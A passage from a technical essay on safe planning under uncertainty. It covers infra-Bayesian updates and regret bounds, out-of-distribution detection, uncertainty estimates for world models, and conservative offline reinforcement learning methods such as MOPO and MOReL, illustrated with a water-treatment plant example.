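The agent should plan to say "tails" every time. If the coin then lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The two answers look equally good, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

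The agent can fix this by remembering what the other branch was worth. If the coin had landed tails, the agent would have earned 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. That branch had a probability of one half, so the agent adds offsets of 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. "Heads" is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The worst cases are again 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails" as planned.

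An affine measure, or a-measure, packages these ingredients. It is a pair (λμ, *b*), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is its weight and *b* is the offset. For a reward function *f* its value is

a(f) = λ E_μ[f] + b

The agent's belief state is a set of a-measures, called an infradistribution, and a policy is worth the smallest value that any a-measure in the set gives it. Aryal and colleagues write the update after an observation *L* as

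(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)f))

Here *L* equals 1 on histories that agree with the observation and 0 on all others. The first part of the result keeps only the histories that remain possible, and the second adds the expected reward from those the observation ruled out. The agent then rescales everything so that a sure reward of 0 is worth 0 and a sure reward of 1 is worth 1. If the set has a single member, this is Bayes' rule.

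The same rule fixes the problem of the lamp with unknown wiring, in which a maximin planner would give up reward to avoid looking. The risky action earns 100 if the valve is open, and the safe action earns 30. Suppose the agent plans to take the risky action whatever the lamp indicates, and the lamp then indicates "open". If the wiring is correct, the risky action contributes ½ × 100 = 50 with an offset of 0. If the wiring is reversed, it contributes 0 with an offset of 50, because a "closed" reading would have meant an open valve. The total is 50 either way. The safe action contributes 15 with the same offsets, so its worst case is 15, and the agent keeps to its plan.

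The drawback of this consistency is that, to compute the offset, the agent must know what it would have done and earned in situations that never arose.

### Regret and how fast it grows

Learning theorists judge a learner by its regret, the gap between what it earned and what it could have earned with better knowledge. In the version that Appel and Kosoy use, a model *M* assigns to each action *a* a credal set *M*(*a*) of distributions over outcomes. On every round the environment may produce the outcome from any distribution in that set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. If f^M(a) is the lower expectation of the reward from action *a*, the regret over *T* rounds is

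T × max over a of f^M(a) − (expected total reward)

A regret bound for *M* must hold in every environment consistent with *M*. The learner is compared with an agent that knows the true hypothesis but not which of the environments consistent with it is the actual one. This modest standard was chosen because stricter ones can be unworkable. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

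Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the learner is then held to the best guarantee among them. Suppose the plant's learner also considers the hypothesis that fish die on at most 2% of the days when the plant discharges sludge. Under this hypothesis, Plan C is worth at least 13 − 0.02 × 50 = 12. If the hypothesis is true, so is the looser one that leaves *q* free, but a learner with low regret against both must average about 12 points a day in the long run instead of settling for 10. The learner can find out whether the 2% limit holds only by discharging sludge and watching the river.

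Kosoy proved the first bounds of this kind in 2024 for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and its choices have no effect on later rounds. Each option has a fixed credal set that the agent doesn't know, but the agent does know the list of hypotheses. For a large class of hypotheses with a linear structure, regret grows in proportion to √*T*, so four times as many rounds halve the average shortfall per round. This is also the best possible rate for ordinary bandit problems. Leaving part of the world unspecified therefore need not slow learning by more than a constant factor, at least when the rest has this linear structure.

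Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much broader range of problems. Their method forecasts outcomes with an algorithm that imitates a prediction market, then chooses actions that either earn high rewards or help distinguish between hypotheses. For robust Markov decision processes with *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes of *H* steps each, the regret is at most about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The previous bound was about H²(SAT²)^(1/3). If constants are also ignored, the new bound is smaller once *T* exceeds roughly S⁷A/H⁶, which is 6,400 episodes for 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps. Appel and Kosoy state that their algorithm is not computationally efficient, so it isn't a practical way to learn, even though the bound limits how much experience it needs.

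### Which problems a computer can solve

Kosoy and Pathak's October 2026 paper addresses that gap for bandits. It gives an algorithm whose regret grows as √*T*, up to logarithmic factors, and whose running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The assumptions are narrow:

- The options and the outcomes are points in two balls, and the reward is a linear function of both.
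- Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that connect the chosen option to the average outcome. The equations leave some directions open, and the environment may do anything in those directions.
- The solutions of the equations must not come close to merely touching the edge of the outcome ball.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (the shape made by all probability distributions over a finite list of possibilities), if the options form a general polytope, or if the equations have a slightly richer form. In these cases, finding the best option is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best option for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still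 hard.

The proofs are new. Kosoy and Pathak disclose that GPT-6 Astra improved their rate from T^(2/3) to √T and that AI models drafted the proofs in the appendix, which the two then revised.

The simpler of the two algorithms maintains an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that represents the average outcomes the environment has produced so far for the options played. It plays the option whose worst case inside the ellipsoid is best, and enlarges the ellipsoid when a block of rounds gives an average outside it. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some option, the algorithm plays that option to learn about it. Kosoy and Pathak describe this as "optimism in the face of uncertainty", a standard way to keep regret low. The learner is pessimistic only about what it has already seen the environment do. It may choose an option precisely because it has no data on it, which is roughly the opposite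 of what a safeguard against unfamiliar actions should do.

### The 2026 experiments

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. They first checked that it behaves exactly like a Bayesian learner when its belief state has only one a-measure.

They then gave the agent two options whose chances of yielding a reward of 1 could change every round within known limits (0.3 to 0.7 for the first and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second). The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Bayesian agents that were certain of one combination of these limits could pick the first and average as little as 0.3. The comparison is weak, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, because a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over these ranges would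 also pick the second option.

The most informative experiment uses a trap. One option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 option also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which option is which but none for whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents start with probabilities for both. The table gives the results for Bayesian agents that always choose the option with the highest expected reward.

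| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior and exactly as well as a Bayesian with the right one. A Bayesian agent that explores by acting on randomly sampled hypotheses does only slightly better than the one with the wrong prior, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5%. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about 100 times the Bayesian's.

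The numbers are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped option. Under these assumptions, each such pull loses 9.6 points in expectation, so the typical infra-Bayesian agent in a risky world pulled the trapped option once, before it could tell the options apart. In a safe world, the typical agent gave up 0.4 points per round in 99 of the 100 rounds. For a Bayesian who thinks the world is risky with probability α, the higher-reward option has an expected value of 0.7 − 10α and the other has 0.3, so a prior of 5% would have been enough to make the Bayesian cautious too.

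The experiment therefore shows that an infra-Bayesian agent is robust to a wrong probability for a danger that is already among its hypotheses. Every agent's hypotheses included the risky world from the start, so the experiment did not test a danger that was missing from them.

### Do partial hypotheses cover unknown unknowns?

Diffractor and Vanessa present infra-Bayesianism as a solution to the problem that the truth is missing from the learner's list of hypotheses. It considerably weakens the assumption that the list contains the truth, since "fish die on at most 2% of days" is much easier to get right than a complete model of a river. But the regret bounds still require the real environment to satisfy some hypothesis on the list. If fish die on 10% of days and the 2% limit is the loosest hypothesis available, the bounds don't apply.

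The engineers can ensure that the list always contains a true hypothesis by adding one that allows everything. But under that hypothesis every action has the same worst case, so its guarantee is useless. To get a useful guarantee, someone has to commit to a claim that could be false.

Leaving a variable free also gives no protection by itself. In the worked case, maximin rejected plan C because fish deaths carried a 50-point penalty. If the engineers leave *q* free but forget the penalty, plan C scores 13 for every value of *q*, so maximin chooses it. The loss has to depend on the variable, so in a safety check the safety specification must mention it.

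Even that isn't enough if the hypothesis leaves the river unconstrained under every plan. Suppose the engineers are too unsure of their river model to rule out fish deaths under plan A. Plan A's worst case becomes 10 − 50 = −40, plan C's is still −37, and maximin picks plan C. Ignorance that applies equally to all plans cancels out of the comparison, so the hypothesis has to include some knowledge that a safer plan is safer. The method can therefore handle effects that the builders have thought of but can't predict. It can't handle effects that nobody has thought of, because the hypothesis has no variables for them and the loss doesn't include them.

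Irreversible mistakes are the other major difficulty. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the standard example of two environments in which one first move leads forever to heaven and the other forever to hell, with the moves swapped between the environments. No learner can have low regret in both, because it can't tell which environment it is in until it has made the move. According to the essay, neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what an agent should do when such traps may exist, and infra-Bayesianism isn't meant to provide one. The essay also calls the theory's general performance guarantees "pretty weak". It predates the considerably stronger bounds of 2024 to 2026, but those bounds are for settings that exclude traps, since choices in a bandit problem don't affect later rounds and the bounds for Markov decision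 processes count regret over separate episodes.

The plant's learner would face this problem because it can learn that a discharge is harmless only by trying it, and the first discharge might permanently destroy the fishery. The engineers could instead fix a single hypothesis in advance and switch off learning. If that hypothesis is true, its worst-case guarantee holds from the first day without experiments. But if the hypothesis leaves *q* free, the plant will keep paying to haul its sludge away forever, even if discharging it into the river would have been harmless.

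## Measuring how far a plan leaves the data

A hypothesis that allows every outcome outside the confident region helps only if the region's edge is in the right place. The water plant has a single input, and engineers can read the edge off the records, which cover doses from 10 to 40 milligrams per liter. But a robot's camera delivers thousands of numbers at every step, and nobody can list the combinations that the robot's training data covered. Engineers therefore use an estimator, a procedure that computes *u*(π), which measures how little confidence a prediction deserves. The table lists five common kinds of estimator.

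| Estimator | What goes in | What comes out | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process variance | The new input and all recorded inputs | The variance of the predicted outcome | Nearby inputs have similar outcomes, to a degree that the engineers specify |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several models' predictions for the new input | The spread of the predictions | The models differ wherever the data leave the answer open |
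| Density or likelihood | The new input | Its probability density under a model of the training inputs | Foreign inputs have lower density than familiar ones |
| Feature distance | A network's internal representation of the new input | Its distance from the representations of training inputs | The representation keeps whatever makes foreign inputs different |
| Conformal prediction | A prediction and the model's errors on held-out cases | A range with a stated chance of containing the outcome | The new case is exchangeable with the held-out cases |

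### Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′) specifies how closely the outcomes at two inputs vary together. A common kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the connection fades with distance. Suppose the engineers have recorded outcomes **y** at *n* inputs, with measurement noise of variance σ². The prediction for a new input *x*\* has

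mean = k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k\*

Here *K* is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of recorded inputs, *k*\* is the vector of kernel values between *x*\* and each recorded input, and *I* is the identity matrix.

The outcomes **y** appear in the mean but not in the variance. With the kernel and noise fixed, the engineers could compute the variance from the doses the operators had tried, without any turbidity measurements. Suppose the only record is one day at a dose of 40, with ℓ = 10 and σ² = 0.01. The variance is then about 0.01 at a dose of 40, 0.02 at 41, 0.64 at 50 and almost exactly 1 at 70, which is its value with no data. Unlike Walley's interval, the variance depends on the distance between doses. But it would be the same whether the turbidity on that day was 0.3 or 30, and even if turbidity jumped sharply at a dose of 41.

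The variance therefore measures distance from the data, not error, and the kernel sets the units. If the engineers choose ℓ = 30 instead, the variance at a dose of 70 falls from 1 to 0.64 with no new data. In practice they usually fit ℓ and σ² to the outcomes, so a surprising measurement can change the variance, but with a standard kernel it does so by changing settings that apply to every dose.

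Connecting distance to error requires a further assumption about how rough the true function is. If there is no noise and the function has a norm of at most *B*, which roughly means it is no rougher than functions typical of the kernel, the error at *x*\* is at most *B* times the square root of the variance. Finite data cannot establish an upper limit on *B*, because the function may be rough between the recorded inputs.

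### Disagreement within an ensemble

Exact Gaussian-process calculations become expensive with large datasets, so builders of neural world models usually train an ensemble, a group of networks with different random starting weights. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formulas for *M* models that predict the next state from a state *s* and an action *a*:

μ(s, a) = (1/M) Σ f_m(s, a)

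u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

Like the plant's five models, the networks have to agree only where there is data, so a large *u* suggests that they are extrapolating. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the exploration method Plan2Explore uses the same signal to send an agent toward unfamiliar states, whereas a safeguard uses it to keep the agent away from them.

Simple algebra shows what disagreement can establish. If *y* is the true next state, then

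(1/M) Σ ‖f_m − y‖² = ‖μ − y‖² + u

The left side is the models' average squared error, so if *u* is large, at least some of the models must be wrong. The models agree when *u* is small, but the error of their average, ‖μ − y‖², can still be any size. If a faulty sensor had recorded low values for years and the true turbidity at a dose of 30 was 1.5, the plant's five models would still agree on about 0.3 and *u* would be tiny.

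Models trained alike are likely to make the same mistakes. They learn from the same records, including any measurement errors, and take the same variables as input. They usually have the same architecture too, so they tend to extrapolate in similar ways. Varying the starting weights captures only the uncertainty about which solution training will find. Using different architectures or different subsets of the records adds some variety, but can't correct an error present in all the records.

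An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for training. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026), a doctoral thesis on Bayesian neural networks, develops an alternative that needs less compute. It randomly changes the weights of a single network, but only in directions that, to a first approximation, leave its predictions on the training data unchanged. If a new prediction changes a lot when the weights are changed this way, the data did not determine it. According to the thesis, larger models and datasets reduce overconfidence but do not remove its underlying cause.

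### Density, and distance in a network's features

Another approach is to model the probability density of the training inputs and reject any new input where that density is low. Researchers long regarded this as a natural way to recognize out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data by some stated measure. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this method could fail badly. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN.

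The model needed 2.389 bits per dimension for the house numbers and 3.464 for new photographs of animals and vehicles, the kind of image it was trained on. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers were on average more likely by about 3,300 bits, each of which is a factor of two. Glow trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits (1.833 bits per dimension) than to clothing (2.958). Two other kinds of generative model showed the same pattern. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles.

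A biased coin helps explain how this is possible. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet anyone who saw it would suspect that the coin's bias was not 60%. Similarly, the point of highest density may be nothing like a typical sample.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that an input's density under the familiar data doesn't measure how likely the input would be under another source. In their example, familiar values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and foreign ones from a normal distribution with mean 2. A model with the correct mean of 0 gives low density to familiar values far below zero as well as to foreign ones. If its mean is moved toward minus infinity, the model describes the familiar data terribly but detects the foreign data as well as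 possible. Li, Lu and colleagues also found that a diffusion transformer, a much more recent kind of image generator, can fail catastrophically at detecting foreign data.

Feature-based methods avoid modeling the raw input. They take the internal representation *e*(*x*) that a trained network computes just before its final answer, and usually measure the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the features' different scales and correlations:

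d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Here μ_c is the average representation of class *c* in the training data, and Σ is the features' covariance matrix.

The difficulty is that training does little to preserve information a network doesn't need for its task. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. They measured how well the dogs could be detected as foreign using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input scores as more foreign than a randomly chosen familiar one. The Mahalanobis distance gave 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing, because the network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats.

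To estimate how well any feature-based method could do, they also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, though a real detector would never have both to train on. Even with the largest network they tested, trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on a difficult set of foreign images. A nonlinear classifier might do somewhat better. Real detectors do worse because nobody knows in advance which features will matter. Keeping only the most useful dimensions improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the best dimensions for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others.

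### When more data makes detection worse

A classifier's uncertainty about its answer was a poor way to detect foreign images in the same tests. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the common uncertainty scores also accepted more than 60% of foreign ones on average across 14 image networks. Some familiar images are ambiguous because they contain several objects, and some foreign images closely resemble a known class.

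Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty doesn't avoid this problem, because it can vanish everywhere as familiar data accumulate. A straight line fitted to the plant's records is an example. If the doses are spread evenly from 10 to 40 and the noise variance is σ², the variance of the fitted line is about σ²/*n* at a dose of 25 and 28σ²/*n* at a dose of 70. With 28,000 records, the variance at 70 is only a thousandth of σ², though the operators have never tried that dose. The calculation is correct if turbidity follows a straight line, but there are no records above 40 to test that. With a Gaussian process that uses the kernel above, the variance at 70 stays high, because the model assumes that records at such distant doses reveal little about turbidity there.

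Li and colleagues studied classifiers that meet new kinds of object, and a planner's needs are somewhat different. It doesn't much matter whether a state comes from a new distribution if the world model still predicts it correctly. Li and colleagues similarly note that many applications need a model to handle a changed input instead of rejecting it. They also tested "outlier exposure", which trains a network to be uncertain on a collection of foreign examples. It improved detection of most new kinds of object but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images. A safeguard therefore needs an estimate that rises with the model's error, and recognizing novelty isn't enough.

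### What can be learned from familiar data alone

Detecting when a plan leaves the data is hard partly because a detector has to learn the boundary of the familiar region from examples on only one side. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that learning it is impossible in several general settings, though they note that some of the proofs' conditions may not hold in practice.

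Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show which further assumptions make OOD detection learnable. Their detector is trained only on familiar examples and must then sort a mixture of familiar and foreign ones. This is learnable if a gap of at least some known distance τ separates the two kinds. The detector can then accept every input within τ of a training example, since no foreign input can be that close, and its errors on familiar inputs disappear as the examples fill the familiar region. If the familiar region also has a known maximum size, the theory gives a sufficient number of examples in advance. Without a known gap, non-overlapping regions alone aren't enough, because any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many boundaries, but detection is learnable if the regions also have suitably smooth densities.

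These results are encouraging for tasks such as recognizing a new kind of object, where a gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases is plausible. They help less with continuous actions, because an operator can raise the dose from 40 to 70 in tiny steps, and no gap separates the doses the model predicts well from those it doesn't. Someone still has to decide how far beyond the records to trust the model, just as someone has to choose the length scale of a Gaussian process.

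### Conformal prediction and inputs that a planner chooses

Conformal prediction uses any model's past errors to build ranges that contain the true value with a chosen probability. For 90% coverage, engineers record the size of the model's error on each of 99 cases not used for training, take the 90th smallest error, *q*, and report each new prediction as a range from *q* below it to *q* above it. This coverage is guaranteed even if the model is poor, provided the 100 cases, old and new, are exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places in the ranking (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest and therefore no larger than *q*.

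A planner breaks this assumption because it uses the model to choose the new case. Suppose it considers 100 plans, and the reported ranges are correct for 90 of them. For the other ten, the model predicts far too little turbidity, which makes them look especially good. A planner that picks the plan with the best prediction will probably choose one of these ten. The range for the plan that the plant carries out may therefore almost always be wrong, even though 90% of the ranges are correct. The basic method also gives a dose of 70 the same margin *q* as a dose of 30, even if every held-out case had a dose between 10 and 40.

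Statisticians can sometimes correct for a known change in the inputs by giving more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new ones, but this only works if there are some similar cases. The engineers could instead hold out cases that the planner chose, but they would then have to carry out the planner's choices before they had a guarantee, and collect new cases whenever the planner changed.

Delgrange (2026) notes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that current ways of estimating how faithfully a simplified model represents its environment often assume fixed data or full exploration. A policy that keeps learning violates both assumptions. In his example, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor finds a rarely used shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot could collide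 with forklifts it has never seen there.

### Measurements on world models

The most direct tests compare an estimator with the world model's actual errors. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested disagreement among five predictors of a simulated running robot. The predictors shared an image network but started from different random weights. The rank correlation between disagreement and error (1 is a perfect ordering, 0 is no relationship) was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, close to the training data. With random actions it was 0.027, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so disagreement was useless in the conditions where a safeguard would need it most.

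Two other families of model gave better results on a mix of situations nearer to and further from the training data. The correlations were 0.776 and 0.417 for disagreement, compared with 0.521 and 0.140 for distance from the training data in feature space. Combining disagreement and distance equally had slightly improved the ranking in the first family, but when Vakalis tried this on the other two, it did slightly worse than disagreement alone. All these tests used the same running task, so they show that the estimators perform inconsistently, but not how well they work in general.

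An uncertainty estimate that ranks errors correctly is enough to compare plans, but a fixed threshold also requires the estimate to have the right scale. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a reproduction of a robotic world model, measures ranking and scale separately. On four independent 400-step trajectories, ensemble uncertainty appeared to rank one-step prediction errors no better than chance, with 23 of 45 dimensions in the right direction. Four trajectories are too few to show that uncertainty does not rank these errors.

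Ensembles are usually impractical for video world models, which may have billions of parameters. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead add a small network that predicts the probability that the error in each small part of a generated video is below a threshold. They train it with proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best average score only by reporting the true probability. On recordings of a robot arm, two versions had correlations of −0.373 and −0.172 between confidence and error, where a perfect ordering would give −1. A third had a positive correlation, which became −0.130 after the researchers excluded large errors, which were rare in its training data.

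Mei and colleagues then recorded 50 trajectories on a real robot with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or attachments to the gripper. The uncertainty maps they present highlight invented objects and other visible mistakes. This is useful evidence, but they acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee of calibration covers only the training distribution. *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) also reports higher uncertainty when text-to-video models are less accurate, using a method that needs no access to a model's internals.

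Generating several videos and checking whether they differ is less reliable. *CaliBench* (2026) tests six video models on nine scenes with known odds, generating 32 videos for each pair of model and scene. Most pairs were significantly miscalibrated. In a scene with dice, Google's Veo 3.1 produced the same result every time, so treating agreement between samples as confidence would have made a random outcome look certain.

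### Why confidence in each step is not confidence in the plan

A plan with many steps feeds each prediction into the next. Suppose the world model's error on a single step is at most ε, and the real world multiplies a difference between two states by at most *L* per step. If *e*_t is the gap between the predicted and real states after *t* steps, then

e_{t+1} ≤ L e_t + ε

Starting from a correct state, the gap after *h* steps is at most ε(Lʰ − 1)/(L − 1), or *h*ε when *L* = 1. With ε = 0.01 and 20 steps, the bound is about 0.05 if *L* = 0.8, 0.2 if *L* = 1 and 1.87 if *L* = 1.2. A model with the same error per step can therefore be accurate enough for a long plan in a stable system but not in an unstable one.

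The bound also requires the single-step error to stay below ε at every state the model predicts along the way. Engineers measure ε on real states from their data, but a long prediction may pass through states that never occur. Low estimated uncertainty at step 30 shows at most that the model can predict what follows from the state it predicted, not that the plan would lead to that state.

Vakalis found serious errors after only five steps. She made the same small changes to the actions in the simulator and in the world model, and compared their effects on the robot's speed. For three models of one type, the predictions were less accurate than predicting no effect. These models' features as a whole changed in roughly the right direction, so a check on them would have looked reassuring, but the part that encoded speed changed by about twice the right amount and in directions nearly unrelated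 to the correct ones. Five models of another type failed less severely, predicting almost no effect.

Over longer predictions, the uncertainty can fall while the error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the world model used in Dreamer, an agent that learns from imagined experience. They trained the model five times on each of four simulated movement tasks and measured uncertainty with an ensemble of five predictors. They then had the model predict 50 steps ahead without new observations, and ran the same actions in the simulator to see where the robot's body would have been.

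When a prediction started from an unfamiliar state, the disagreement was rightly high at first. It soon fell to the level of familiar states, even though the predicted body positions moved further from the real ones. Berger and colleagues explain this as an attractor effect, in which the model's predictions drift back toward situations that are common in its training data. Their evidence for this mechanism comes mainly from inspecting two-dimensional plots of the model's internal states. The gap between uncertainty and error is better established, because it appeared in two versions of the model. Error and uncertainty both grew in an ensemble that worked directly with the robot's physical state, so the failure may be specific to models that learn their own compressed representation.

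The predictions also systematically overestimated the reward, probably because the trained agent did well in most of the familiar situations. A planner that added up the disagreement over all 50 steps could rate a plan as both safe and rewarding because the model had stopped predicting where the plan would really lead.

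## Penalties, forbidden regions and safety filters in planning

A world model that drifts toward rewarding situations is especially harmful in a planner, because the plans with the best predicted scores are disproportionately ones the model overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each truly worth 10 points, using a model whose errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. Although the model is not biased toward any plan, the winning plan's predicted score will average about 15, while its true value is still 10. With 10,000 plans, that average rises to nearly 18.

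The effect is worse when the model's errors are larger for some plans than for others. If 90 familiar plans have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 and ten unfamiliar ones have errors with a standard deviation of 5, the planner picks one of the ten about 99% of the time. It therefore favors the plans the model predicts least accurately, even though its search works correctly.

Researchers have studied this conservatism mainly in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to earn reward using only a fixed set of records, so the agent can't try an action to check whether the model predicted its consequences correctly. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies for four simulated robots inside models learned from such records. Without safeguards, the policies did fairly well at first, but for three of the robots performance could fall quickly after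 a few hundred rounds of further training inside the model.

### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest remedy charges the agent for uncertainty. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r(s, a) for taking action *a* in state *s* with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

and then train the agent inside the learned model as usual. This applies the penalty rule to each step instead of to a whole plan, with *u* as an estimate of the model's error.

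Yu and colleagues prove that the penalized return is a lower bound on the true return if *u* is never smaller than the model's error. Let T be the real transition probabilities and T̂ the model's. Let η(π) be the total reward that policy π earns in reality, with each later step discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, and let η̂(π) be the same total in the model. V(s) is what π would earn in reality from state *s* onward. The amount by which the model overrates a single step is

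G(s, a) = E[V(s′) under T̂] − E[V(s′) under T]

Now consider a run that follows the model for *j* steps and reality after that. Raising *j* by one changes the expected return by a discounted G. These changes add up to the whole difference between an imagined run and a real one:

η̂(π) − η(π) = γ Ē[G(s, a)]

where Ē is the discounted sum of expected values over the steps of the imagined run.

Nobody can compute G, because it depends on the unknown V. But if rewards never exceed r_max in size, V never exceeds r_max/(1 − γ). So G is at most r_max/(1 − γ) times d(s, a), the largest difference between T̂ and T in the expected value of any function that ranges from −1 to 1. If u(s, a) ≥ d(s, a) everywhere and λ = γr_max/(1 − γ), then

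η(π) ≥ Ē[r(s, a) − λu(s, a)]

The policy that maximizes the right-hand side has a true return at most 2λĒ[u] below that of any other policy, where Ē[u] is the total uncertainty the other policy encounters in the model. It should therefore do about as well as the policy that produced the records, since *u* should be small along that policy's trajectories.

The condition on *u* is hard to meet. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, λ is 99, so an error of *d* = 0.01 leads to a penalty of 0.99, almost the entire reward that a step can earn. Measuring *d* also requires knowing the real transition probabilities, so Yu and colleagues instead use the largest standard deviation that any model in an ensemble predicts. They choose λ by trial and acknowledge that their error estimate lacks theoretical guarantees. Using this estimate also penalizes ordinary randomness, even where the model predicts the probabilities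 correctly.

The penalty still worked well in tests, raising the average score on 11 of 12 standard datasets compared with the same kind of training without it. In another test, the records came from a simulated robot learning to run, and the new task was to jump while running. The penalized agent scored about 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best run in the records. The agent had learned to go beyond the recorded data when the predicted gain outweighed the penalty.

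For the water plant, let *u* be the difference between the highest and lowest of the five models' turbidity predictions, and let λ be 5 points per NTU.

| Plan | Score | Spread (NTU) | Penalty | Penalized score | Highest predicted turbidity (NTU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 0.32 |
| B | 14 | 1.8 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| C | 13 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 12.8 | 0.32 |

Adding the penalty changes the planner's choice from plan B, the untried dose, to plan C, which discharges sludge into the river. Any λ above about 0.57 rejects B, but no λ makes the planner choose A, because A and C receive the same penalty and C still scores three points higher. Requiring all five models to predict turbidity below the limit of 1.0 NTU also rejects B and allows C. Both safeguards depend only on predicted turbidity, which the discharge doesn't change.

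### Closing off the unknown region

MOReL forbids the actions that MOPO penalizes. A detector labels a state-action pair "known" if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α, and "unknown" otherwise. The error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the model and its real probability. Kidambi and colleagues then alter the model so that every unknown action leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent cannot leave and which gives a reward of −κ at every step. An action without the guarantee counts as unknown even if the model happens to be right about it.

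Suppose κ equals R_max, the largest size a reward can have, and the starting conditions are known exactly. Then a policy's value in the altered model exceeds its true value by at most

2γR_max α / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, this is 19,800α. Total returns lie between −100 and 100, so the guarantee is empty once α reaches about 1%.

The altered model can underestimate a policy's value by much more, because it treats the whole unknown region as a disaster. The additional error is at most (2R_max/(1 − γ)) E[γᵀ], where T is the number of steps before the policy would first enter that region in reality. With the same numbers, this bound is about 181 points if the policy enters after 10 steps but only 1.3 points if it enters after 500. The prohibition therefore does the most harm when the best policy needs to do something unfamiliar early on. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in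 the worst case, no offline method can do much better.

The working version labels an action unknown if the predictions of any two of its four networks differ by more than a chosen threshold. In the experiments, a policy's value in the altered model tracked its real value and never substantially exceeded it. Results depended heavily on the quality of the records. A simulated hopping robot scored 3,642 when a partly trained policy produced the records and 2,354 when an untrained one did.

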